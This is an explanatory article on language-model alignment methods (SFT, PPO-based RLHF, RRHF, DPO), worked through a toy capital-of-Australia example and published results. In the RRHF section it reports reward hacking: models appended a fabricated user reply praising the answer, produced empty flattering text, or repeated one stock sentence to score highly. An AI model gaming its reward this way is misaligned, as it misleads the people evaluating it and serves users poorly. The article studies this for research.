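# Ranking-based, token-level and data-curation methods for aligning language models: how fine their supervision is and what they cost

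## How fine-tuning turns judgements about text into changes in a model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. Developers first pretrain it on a huge body of text, much of it from the web, which produces a model that continues whatever text it receives. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong pretrained model. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continues with George W. Bush, followed by the governor of Florida and a run of unrelated dated entries. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives the name and the dates in office and stops. Developers call this further training fine-tuning, and call it alignment when its purpose is to bring a model's responses closer to what people want.

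Alignment of this kind starts when someone makes a judgement about text, by writing a good answer, marking one of two answers as better, or underlining a wrong word. An algorithm then uses that judgement to adjust billions of numbers inside the network. Methods differ in how much text each judgement covers, how small a piece of text the training treats separately, and what they cost. The question "What is the capital of Australia?" illustrates most of this process.

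### Tokens, log-probabilities and supervised fine-tuning

A token is the unit of text a model produces: a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these, and since products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, practitioners take logarithms and add. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write the log-probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

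$$\log \Pr(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \Pr(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the $i$-th. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it lies to zero the more probable the text.

Take two possible answers, with invented log-probabilities:

| Response | The | capital | is | Canberra / Sydney | . | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better: "The capital is Canberra." | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −1.2 | −0.1 | −1.7 | −0.34 |
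| Worse: "The capital is Sydney." | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −1.0 | −0.20 |

The sums correspond to probabilities of about 18% and 37%, so this model produces the wrong answer about twice as often as the right one. The whole gap of 0.7 between the sums comes from a single token. The means rank the two answers in the same order because both have five tokens. When answers differ in length, the sum and the mean can rank them differently, because every extra token lowers the sum.

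The simplest way to fix the model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to reproduce the good response. Training minimizes the loss, which is minus the log-probability of the response. For the Canberra answer, the loss is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 1.2 + 0.1 = 1.7. As Xiao and Zhu describe it, the model reads the prompt and response as one sequence, and the training code sets the loss on the prompt to zero. Every response token carries the same weight, and "Canberra" supplies 1.2 of the 1.7 only because the model gave it a low probability.

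SFT does not label "Sydney" as wrong. The probability of "Sydney" falls as that of "Canberra" rises only because the probabilities at one position must add up to one. If the training set had given "Sydney" as the answer, the same method would have trained the model to produce it, with the loss starting from 1.0.

### From a comparison to a score

Xiao and Zhu's main argument for learning from comparisons is that some qualities are easier to recognise than to demonstrate. People often cannot spell out what they want from a response, but they can say which of two they like better. A preference pair records such a choice by marking one response to a prompt as chosen and the other as rejected. Annotators can also rate single responses or rank a longer list. However, different people use rating scales differently, and a model trained to match the raw numbers inherits the inconsistency.

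Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns the pairs into a score. Developers take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train this reward model so that chosen responses score higher than rejected ones. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons:

$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma\big(R(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - R(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

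Here $R$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model scores the Canberra answer +1 and the Sydney answer −1. The difference is 2, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the Canberra answer is $\sigma(2)$, or about 0.88, and the loss is −log 0.88, or about 0.13.

Only the difference between the two scores matters here, so 11 and 9 fit the pair as well as any other scores 2 points apart. Reinforcement learning, however, uses the score of each response by itself. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) notes that practitioners often shift the scores so that responses from the SFT model average zero, which makes reinforcement learning more stable.

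### The PPO pipeline and its four models

The next stage trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a language model that chases its score without restraint ends up with text that scores well and serves people badly. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting point. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the objective as

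$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses is from the reference model's. It is the average, over responses from the policy, of the log-probability under the policy minus the log-probability under the reference model. There are too many possible responses to enumerate, so implementations sample some and add up the differences token by token.

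If training in the toy case raises the log-probability of "Canberra" from −1.2 to −0.3 and lowers that of "Sydney" from −0.5 to −1.5, the difference at the fourth token is +0.9 for a sampled Canberra answer and −1.0 for a sampled Sydney answer. Weighting these differences by the new probabilities (0.74 and 0.22) and treating all other tokens as one gives a divergence of about 0.41 at that position, compared with zero for identical distributions.

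The algorithm that first did this job for language models is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It needs four networks, and *Efficient RLHF* sets out where each comes from:

| Model | Starts as | During PPO | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | copy of the SFT model | trains | the response, token by token |
| Reference model | copy of the SFT model | frozen | a log-probability for each token of the response |
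| Reward model | trained earlier on preference pairs | frozen | one score for the whole response |
| Value model | copy of the reward model | trains | one estimate for each token |

*OPPO* (2025) describes the order of a single training step. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the reference model supplies the KL penalty. At each token, the value model estimates the expected score from that point on. The algorithm then computes each token's advantage, which is how much better the outcome was after that token than the value model had estimated before it. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the rest. A run repeats this step hundreds of times.

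PPO itself adds a limit on how far each step moves the policy. For every token, it divides the probability under the current policy by the probability under the policy that generated the batch. Once this ratio rises past $1+\varepsilon$ for a good token, or falls below $1-\varepsilon$ for a bad one, that token stops contributing to the update. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a batch can raise the probability of "Canberra" from 0.30 to roughly 0.36, and any further increase requires a new batch. The policy that generated the batch changes throughout the run, whereas the reference model stays fixed. Xiao and Zhu use one symbol for both, which can confuse readers comparing their equations with Lambert's.

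### One score, many tokens

The reward model scores an answer only after the last token. *RED* (2024) points out that the reward is therefore zero at every token except the final one, and only the KL term varies from token to token. A 500-token answer gets a single score, which doesn't show which tokens contributed to it. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

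Some algorithms do not try to work out which tokens earned the score. RLOO, for example, has no value model. It samples several responses to the same prompt, compares each score with the average of the others, and, as Lambert explains, gives every token of a response the same advantage. If the Canberra answer gets +1 and the Sydney answer −1, then "The" is pushed up as strongly as "Canberra" in the first answer and down just as strongly in the second, although it is not a mistake there. These errors cancel because both answers open with the same three tokens in the same context. Two long essays share almost no context, so their errors cancel only on average, over many samples. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* that this makes gradients noisier and that training needs more samples to reach the same result.

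In principle, a value model can do better by giving credit or blame only to the token that decides the answer. If the value model is perfect and every answer other than Canberra scores −1, the expected score before the fourth token is 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × (−1) = −0.4. It has been −0.4 since the start, so "The", "capital" and "is" have an advantage of zero. "Canberra" raises the expected score to +1, an advantage of 1.4, while "Sydney" lowers it to −1, an advantage of −0.6. The full stop doesn't change the expected score, so its advantage is also zero.

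Value models are imperfect in practice. They learn from the same end-of-response scores, and they can only spread this information accurately over the tokens if they predict well how a half-finished text will end. Common implementations also blend in the advantages of later tokens, a technique called generalised advantage estimation, so earlier tokens receive some of the credit for later ones. Several groups have tried to get more information from the reward model. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) divides the score among tokens according to the reward model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly each token feeds into its output. *SCAR* (2025) divides it with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for splitting a joint payoff among the players.

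Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Xiao and Zhu offer two reasons why end-of-response rewards have worked so well in RLHF. First, the learner sums rewards from each token to the end of the response, so every token gets a signal, however crude. Second, the quality of a text often becomes clear only when the text is complete, so judging a fragment may give worse information than judging the whole. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) adds that rewards at every step make learning easier but don't always give a better final result. These arguments look strongest for short chat answers. For agents that take many actions before anyone can tell whether they succeeded, *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) still calls credit assignment a central challenge.

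### Label granularity and loss granularity

Yang and colleagues use the term "granularity mismatch" for the problem that people compare whole texts while language models train on tokens. Label granularity is the smallest piece of text on which a person or model records a judgement, which may be a set of responses, one response, a sentence or a token. Loss granularity is the smallest piece of text that gets its own weight or target in the training loss.

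A judgement and the training signal derived from it often differ in how fine they are. In SFT, each position has its own target, the token in the demonstration, but the only judgement is that the whole response is worth imitating. PPO gives each token its own advantage, but the only label behind it is that response A is better than response B. RLOO starts from the same label and gives every token in a response the same weight.

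Yang and colleagues trained a reward function that scores single tokens, using only rankings of whole texts as labels. They required that the token scores of each text, added up or averaged, reproduce the ranking. For the toy pair, such a function could give 0.5 to each shared token, 0.9 to "Canberra" and 0.1 to "Sydney", for totals of 2.9 and 2.1, which match the label. But a function that gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" 0.5 each, and scores the full stop 0.9 in one answer and 0.1 in the other, matches it too. A single comparison determines which total should be larger, but not which tokens should account for the difference. Only many comparisons, together with what the network already encodes about language, can make the first, more sensible scoring more likely.

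Finer rewards can still improve results. In a January 2025 update, Yang and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained using PPO with dense rewards scored 49.3 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, against 36.6 with one reward per response. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, the scores were much closer, at 7.93 and 7.76. The developers ran this comparison themselves, with GPT-4o as the judge. The follow-up work also proposes rewarding complete segments of text instead of single tokens, because token-level rewards had turned out too fine.

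Papers use these terms loosely. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) defines granularity by the labels, but classifies as "token-level" two methods, TDPO and SePO, whose labels compare whole responses. It mostly uses "sentence-level" to mean an entire response. A method described as using token-level supervision may therefore have a separate loss for each token but no separate labels.

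Three families of methods use fine-tuning in different ways. Ranking-based methods train the model's own probabilities to put whole responses in the preferred order. RRHF, for example, ranks several responses at once, while DPO learns from pairs without a reward model. Token-level methods give individual tokens their own weights or scores, which may come from ordinary response pairs, edits to a text or a stronger model. Data curation leaves the loss unchanged and improves the examples by selecting, cleaning, rewriting or generating them. Each family has costs for training computation and for producing data. The training cost depends on how many networks must run and whether the policy has to generate text during training. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, point out that demonstrations and preference pairs both require careful and expensive human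 work. Developers can hand part of that work to another model, which replaces some of the annotation cost with computing cost.

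## RRHF: ranking several responses by their probability

A language model assigns a probability to every response, so it can score its own answers. *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in a method called Rank Responses to align Human Feedback, which trains the model to give higher probabilities to the responses people prefer. The method still needs a source of judgements, usually a reward model, but it needs no value model or reference model, and all sampling happens before training starts. It adds about 30 lines of code to a standard supervised fine-tuning script.

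### The loss, step by step

For each prompt, RRHF works as follows:

1. Collect $k$ responses. They can come from the model itself, from other models or from people, and bad responses are useful too.
2. Give each response a reward $r_i$, using a reward model or human judgements.
3. Compute each response's length-normalised log-probability $p_i$, which is the mean log-probability of its tokens.
4. For every pair of responses, check whether the one with the lower reward has the higher $p$. If it does, add the difference to the loss.
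5. Add the SFT loss on the response with the highest reward.

The whole loss is

$$L = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j) \;-\; \sum_{t} \log P(y_{\text{best},t} \mid x, y_{\text{best},<t})$$

In the toy example, the mean log-probability is −0.34 for the Canberra answer and −0.20 for the Sydney answer. The worse answer is ahead by 0.14, so the ranking loss is 0.14. Adding the SFT loss of 1.7 on the Canberra answer gives a total of 1.84. Suppose training then moves the log-probability of "Canberra" from −1.2 to −0.3 and that of "Sydney" from −0.5 to −1.5. The means become −0.16 and −0.40, so the better answer is now ahead and the ranking loss is zero. As long as this order holds, only the SFT loss, now 0.8, changes the model.

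With more than two responses, the ranking loss adds up the differences for every pair in the wrong order. Suppose a third answer, "I don't know.", has a mean log-probability of −0.30 and a reward between the other two. Sydney is ahead of Canberra by 0.14 and ahead of the third answer by 0.10, and the third answer is ahead of Canberra by 0.04, so the loss is 0.28. The loss would be the same whether the rewards were +1, 0 and −1 or +1, 0.99 and −50, because the formula uses them only to order the responses. Yuan and colleagues argue that comparisons are easier to learn from than absolute rewards. The drawback is that the loss treats a dangerous answer the same as a slightly clumsy one if both rank last.

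The ranking term gives every token of a response the same weight, as RLOO does. Both toy answers have five tokens, so raising the log-probability of any one token by 0.1 raises the mean log-probability by 0.02. The effects on the shared opening words cancel here too, but the two full stops follow different words, so training makes the one after "Sydney" less probable even though there is nothing wrong with it. The label covers a set of whole responses, and the ranking loss also works on whole responses, so only the SFT term works token by token.

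The balance between the ranking and SFT terms depends on response length, because the published equations divide the ranking term by the number of tokens but don't do the same for the SFT term. In a 100-token response, each token gets a weight of 0.01 from each wrongly ordered pair and a weight of 1 from the SFT term. Code that averages the SFT loss over the tokens would put both terms on the same scale.

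### Results against PPO

The main experiments used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which pairs each prompt with one response that people chose and one that they rejected. A reward model trained on the same data supplied the rewards. The three starting models each had 7 billion parameters: LLaMA, Meta's pretrained model; Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that Stanford researchers fine-tuned to follow instructions; and Alpaca-sft, which is Alpaca after SFT on the dataset's chosen responses. The starting model generated four responses to each prompt. With the two from the dataset, that made six responses, or 15 pairs to rank.

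The table gives the average reward of each model's responses to test prompts, where higher (closer to zero) is better. The RRHF results use diverse beam search, which generates several probable responses while penalising them for being alike.

| Starting model | Before training | PPO | RRHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −1.89 | −1.62 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | −1.03 | −1.03 |
| Alpaca-sft | −1.46 | −1.25 | −1.19 |

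The RRHF figure for Alpaca averages three runs, which gave −1.01, −1.02 and −1.05. When the researchers switched to top-p sampling, which draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, RRHF reached −0.96. For LLaMA, the higher reward came with worse text. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under another language model (here GPT-2), rose from 20.78 to 67.12 with RRHF and to 42.53 with PPO.

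The reward model that ordered the training responses also graded the test responses, so these scores mostly measure how well each method optimises that model rather than the quality of its responses. The PPO runs used settings that an open-source library had published for a different model with 6 billion parameters, and PPO might have scored higher with better tuning.

The human comparison is more informative. Annotators compared 100 pairs of responses from Alpaca trained with RRHF and Alpaca trained with PPO. RRHF won 27, lost 25 and tied 48. This is a tie overall, although Yuan and colleagues write that RRHF outperforms PPO here. Annotators with no preference would produce a split at least this uneven about 89% of the time in the 52 comparisons that had a winner. Annotators also agreed exactly on only 57.7% of the pairs they judged in common. RRHF's result against the dataset's chosen responses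 is much clearer, with 59 wins, 30 ties and 11 losses.

The ranking term helped in these experiments. Without it, RRHF is just SFT on the best response, and Alpaca reached −1.14, compared with −1.03 for the full loss on the same samples (here from ordinary beam search). Alpaca started at −1.18, so most of the improvement came from ranking. The 0.11 gap is also larger than the 0.04 spread across the three repeated runs.

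The trained model's probabilities can also serve as a reward model. On held-out pairs from the dataset, Alpaca trained with RRHF gave the chosen response a higher $p$ in 61.75% of cases, against 68.49% for the reward model it learned from. Alpaca scored 45.13% before this training, which is worse than guessing, and 46.03% when trained with PPO instead. PPO improved Alpaca's answers without aligning its probabilities with human preferences.

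### A best-of-n learner

Best-of-n sampling improves a model's answers without further training by generating $n$ responses, scoring them all and returning the best. With four samples per prompt, it raised Alpaca's score to −0.97, but every user request requires $n$ generations.

Yuan and colleagues found that the average reward of a model trained with RRHF roughly equals the average reward of the best training response to each prompt. They call RRHF a best-of-n learner because the model learns to produce, in one attempt, a response about as good as the one best-of-n sampling would have picked from the training samples. Every row of this table except the first combines four generated responses with the two from the dataset.

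| Starting model and samples | Mean reward of the samples | Mean reward of the best sample per prompt | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, dataset responses only | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| LLaMA, beam search | −2.26 | −1.26 | −1.27 |
| Alpaca, beam search | −1.31 | −1.00 | −1.03 |
| Alpaca, diverse beam search | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| Same, second round | −1.13 | −0.77 | −0.96 |
| Same, third round | −1.05 | −0.65 | −0.94 |

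The quality of the samples therefore limits how good the result can be, and the starting model matters mainly because it generates them. When the researchers trained on only the dataset's two responses, LLaMA, Alpaca and Alpaca-sft all finished at −1.31, which for Alpaca was worse than its starting score of −1.18.

The last two rows come from repeating the process, with the newly trained model generating the samples for the next round. The rewards keep rising, but the gap between the trained model and its best training samples grows from 0.07 in the first round to 0.29 in the third. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers measured it. Some models had learned to add a made-up user reply confirming that the answer was harmless and helpful, which the reward model scored highly. The researchers cut these additions from the test responses but not from the training responses. They report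 that the two rewards stay close without the cut. In the human comparison, the second-round model beat the first-round model in 10 of 100 cases and tied in the rest.

Sampling responses from a stronger model can raise the quality that RRHF reaches. To train a model called Wombat, the researchers took the prompts from Alpaca's training set and collected five responses to each: two from ChatGPT, one from an earlier OpenAI model, one from LLaMA and one from Alpaca. ChatGPT then rated each response from 1 to 5 for relevance, correctness, coherence and safety, and the sum of the four ratings served as the reward. On 80 test questions, Wombat scored 616 points to Alpaca's 567. It also beat a version of Alpaca trained on ChatGPT's responses with SFT alone, by 612 to 574, which suggests that the gain did not come only from copying a better model. Wombat lost to ChatGPT by 548 to 669.

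### What happened when the model generated its own samples during training

Standard RRHF can omit a KL penalty because its samples are fixed before training. The loss only trains the model to rank those samples correctly and imitate the best one. Yuan and colleagues also tried an online version, closer to PPO, in which a copy of the model being trained generated new samples and was refreshed every 32 optimisation steps.

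When training started from Alpaca, the average reward rose to 0.34, far above any other result in the paper, while perplexity rose from around 14 to 63.78. The researchers read the responses and found friendly text with no content, in which the model thanked the user, said it was glad to help and offered more help. The reward model had learned to score politeness highly, and training on online samples allowed the language model to exploit this. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising after the quality it is supposed to measure has stopped improving.

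The researchers fixed this the way PPO does, by subtracting a KL term, with a coefficient of 0.01, from each response's reward. Because RRHF uses rewards only to order the responses, the penalty moves a response down the ranking when it is much more probable under the new model than under the old one. The average reward fell to −0.86, still higher than with PPO or standard RRHF, and perplexity fell to 19.76. But this version needs a reference model and a coefficient to tune, which the researchers admit defeats the purpose of RRHF.

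The problem doesn't always show up in perplexity. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 to complete film reviews, using a classifier that rewarded positive ones. Online RRHF without a KL penalty reached a reward of 0.990 out of 1, and its perplexity of 32.1 was better than the SFT model's 35.5. Yet the model completed different reviews with the same sentence, "It's a great film and I highly recommend it to anyone." With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the reward dropped to 0.635, about the same as PPO's 0.626 with the same penalty.

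### Where the idea came from and how others changed it

RRHF adapts a method for training summarisation models from *BRIO* (2022), by Liu, Liu and colleagues. They found that when a standard summariser generated two summaries, it gave the better one a higher probability only 54.80% of the time, where "better" meant closer to a human-written summary according to ROUGE, a measure of word overlap. They then trained the model on its own candidate summaries with a ranking loss on length-normalised log-probabilities, plus the usual loss on the human summary. Ranking accuracy rose to 79.63%, and the ROUGE-1 score on a dataset of news articles rose from 44.29 to 47.78.

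BRIO also requires the better summary to be ahead by a margin that grows with the distance between the two in the ranking. Yuan and colleagues dropped the margin because it took time to tune and RRHF worked well without it. They also replaced ROUGE with a reward model and the human summary with the highest-scoring response. BRIO worked best with the ranking loss multiplied by 100, but RRHF did worse in preliminary tests with weights of 10 or 100.

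*SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), published by a Google team a few weeks after RRHF, is a similar method for pairs of responses. It also combines a ranking loss with an SFT-like term, but it compares summed rather than mean log-probabilities and requires the better response to be ahead by a margin of 1. In the toy example, its ranking loss would reach zero only when the Canberra answer was at least about 2.7 times as probable as the Sydney answer.

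The SLiC-HF paper's experiments on summarising Reddit posts support the ranking term more strongly than the RRHF paper's do. According to an automatic judge, a model trained by SFT on the best of eight sampled summaries beat the human-written reference 65.43% of the time, and a model trained with the ranking loss beat it about 86% of the time. The same judge had selected the training pairs, which favours the second method, but human raters also preferred SLiC-HF. Given four summaries, they picked the SLiC-HF one 73% of the time and the one from best-of-eight SFT 5% of the time. Length accounts for some of the difference, since the summaries grew from about 24 words to 38. SLiC-HF still did better than SFT at matched lengths. It also won 66% of human comparisons against a much larger model trained with PPO, but that advantage largely disappeared at similar lengths.

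*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRO, whose loss treats a ranking as a series of choices instead of breaking it into separate pairs. The best response is compared with all the others, then the second best with those that remain, and so on. This is essentially the Plackett–Luce model, a standard formula for the probability of a whole ranking. PRO uses the same mean log-probability as RRHF. For the toy pair, its loss is $\log(1 + e^{0.14})$, or about 0.77, and is still 0.58 after the order is corrected. An optional version brings back the size of the rewards by penalising the model more when the rewards of two responses are far apart.

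| Method | Score for a response | When the ranking loss stops |
|---|---|---|
| BRIO | length-normalised log-probability | when the better response leads by a margin that grows with the distance in rank |
| RRHF | mean log-probability | as soon as the order is right |
| SLiC-HF | sum of log-probabilities | when the better response leads by a fixed margin |
| PRO | mean log-probability | never quite, but it weakens as the lead grows |

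Song and colleagues compared PRO and RRHF on Anthropic's data, using LLaMA-7B and scoring the outputs with a second reward model not used in training. With two responses per prompt, PRO scored 55.35 and RRHF 52.25. When they added a ChatGPT response to each list, PRO rose to 67.97 and RRHF to 63.12. The extra response raised both scores by more than 10 points, while the gap between the methods stayed under 5 points, which fits the best-of-n finding. Because PRO's developers ran the comparison, its results call for some caution.

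Many later losses for ranked lists draw on research into ordering search results. *LiPO* (2024) accepts a graded label between 0 and 1 for each response, so the size of the difference between responses counts again. *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2024) and *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment* (2024) both optimise a version of NDCG, a measure of search quality that gives the most weight to the top of the list. Both get their rankings from a reward model and list this as a limitation, since the reward model may disagree with people.

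### RRHF in 2025 and 2026

Research on ranked lists continues, but RRHF is no longer the main baseline. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, derive training losses from statistical models of how people choose among several options, with DPO as a special case. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) modifies the Plackett–Luce loss to protect against rankings that may be wrong. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, cite RRHF as an early example but test their own losses against a Plackett–Luce version of DPO and a method from Tang and Feng. They argue that splitting a ranking into pairs, as RRHF does, loses information about the ranking as a whole. They also note that developers still use ranked data much less than simple pairs.

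RRHF is still used in small experiments. Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) used a variant in *Learning from Saturated Data* to test whether a model can still learn from questions that it always answers correctly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model, on long sums that it had solved in all eight attempts. Since every answer was correct, they ranked the solutions by the model's average certainty about each token. The share of harder sums that the model solved in a single attempt rose from 10.63% to 29.25%, while SFT raised it to 19.38%. Their variant also weights each pair by the difference in scores, but this had almost no effect when they tested it separately.

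Other tests by Hiss and colleagues raise doubts about the ranking term. On sums that the model usually got wrong, removing the SFT term cut the success rate from 39.75% to 6.69%. The ranking term added at most 1.1 percentage points to single-attempt accuracy, and it did harm at weights of 0.5 and above, including the original RRHF weight of 1. They conclude that in this setting the method works mainly by imitating the best response. This contradicts the original ablation and the SLiC-HF results, but the rankings in this test came from the small model's own judgements, which agreed only weakly with those of a stronger model, so a better judge might have made the ranking term more useful.

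RRHF can also make a model worse when the rankings are poor. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the model's own rankings were slightly negatively correlated with the stronger model's, and training on them with the RRHF variant reduced accuracy from 67.83% to 55.43%. Training with DPO on the same rankings did not reduce accuracy. Hiss and colleagues suggest that RRHF did worse because it fits the whole ranking, while their version of DPO uses only the best and worst responses, and because RRHF has no reference model to limit how far the new model moves.

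## DPO: learning from pairs of responses without a reward model

Unlike RRHF, direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the reference model but drops the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a language model and a frozen earlier copy of it together already define a reward function. Developers can therefore train directly on preference pairs, and the model generates no text during training.

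### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective, the expected reward minus the KL penalty. For any reward function $r$, one distribution over responses does best:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

This formula multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so the probabilities sum to one. The resulting policy $\pi^*$ is optimal because the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on the policy $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

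Suppose the toy answers were only the deciding word, and the reference model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.30, "Sydney" 0.61 and everything else 0.09. The reward $r$ is +1 for "Canberra" and −1 for anything else, and $\beta = 1$. Multiplying each probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ gives 0.82, 0.22 and 0.03, which sum to $Z = 1.07$. Dividing by $Z$ shows that the optimal model answers "Canberra" 76% of the time and "Sydney" 21%.

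For real responses, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute. DPO gets around this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the toy case, the log ratio is 0.93 for "Canberra" and −1.07 for "Sydney". Both are 0.07 below the true rewards, because $\log Z$ is 0.07, but they are exactly 2 apart, as the rewards are. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the probability of a human choice in terms of two language models. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, gives the loss for a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$:

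$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\Delta(y)$ is the log ratio for a response $y$.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that this substitution doesn't limit which preferences can be represented. Reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and each group of such functions contains exactly one that equals $\beta$ times the log ratio. The proof assumes that the reference model gives every response some probability. The same steps work for the Plackett–Luce model, which gives a version of DPO for rankings of more than two responses.

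### The toy pair and the comparison with RRHF

When training starts, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \ln 2$, or 0.693. Suppose training moves the log-probability of "Canberra" from −1.2 to −0.6 and that of "Sydney" from −0.5 to −1.2. The log ratios are now +0.6 and −0.7, a difference of 1.3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original experiments, the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(0.13)$, or 0.630.

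The loss has barely changed, although the odds between the two answers have shifted by a factor of 3.7. Under the implicit reward, the probability that a person would choose the Canberra answer is only 53%. Reaching the 88% that the reward model gave in the earlier example would take a difference of 20 between the log ratios. A difference of 20 is extreme for a five-token answer, but over 400 tokens it is only 0.05 per token.

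The gradient shows what each training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

Here $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, $\beta$ times the log ratio. The step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, scaling both changes by the same weight. In the toy example this weight is 0.05 at the start and 0.047 after the shift, and it shrinks towards zero as the implicit reward of the chosen response rises further above that of the rejected one. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a method without this weight, the model answered requests for summaries by repeating the word "when" dozens of times.

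| | RRHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Score for a response | mean log-probability | sum of log-probabilities, minus the same sum under the reference model |
| Shape of the ranking loss | hinge: zero once the order is right | logistic: weakens but never reaches zero |
| Restraint on the model | SFT term on the best response | reference model |
| Responses per prompt | any number | two |

The reference model also changes which pairs are penalised. RRHF's ranking loss penalises only pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. DPO's loss measures movement away from the reference model, so every pair starts with a loss of 0.693, even those the reference model already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

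### How one weight per pair reaches the tokens

Since the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so is the implicit reward:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \sum_{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

After the shift in the toy example, "Canberra" has a reward of +0.06, "Sydney" has −0.07 and the other tokens have zero. These rewards differ by token, but the only label is for the whole pair, and the gradient gives every token the same weight. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) therefore describes DPO's credit assignment as implicit.

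Overlap between the two responses does some of the work of credit assignment. A token that appears in both, after identical text, contributes the same gradient once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

| Token | Push from the chosen response | Push from the rejected response | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital is" | up, 0.05 per token | down, 0.05 per token | none |
| fourth word | "Canberra" up, 0.05 | "Sydney" down, 0.05 | both act |
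| full stop | up after "Canberra", 0.05 | down after "Sydney", 0.05 | both act |

A pair that differs in one word therefore trains the model only from that word onwards. As in RRHF, the full stops don't cancel because they follow different words. DPO adds up log-probabilities, so the shared opening cancels exactly even when the responses differ in length. RRHF divides by length, so the same opening gets a weight of 1/50 in a 50-token response and 1/100 in a 100-token response, and doesn't fully cancel.

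Cancellation helps much less when two responses diverge early. If one answer opens with "Sure," and the other with "Of course," and the next 200 words are identical, those words still follow different prefixes. DPO pushes the probability of each word up after the preferred opening and down after the rejected one. The network probably represents the two contexts similarly, so most of these pushes should offset each other, but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

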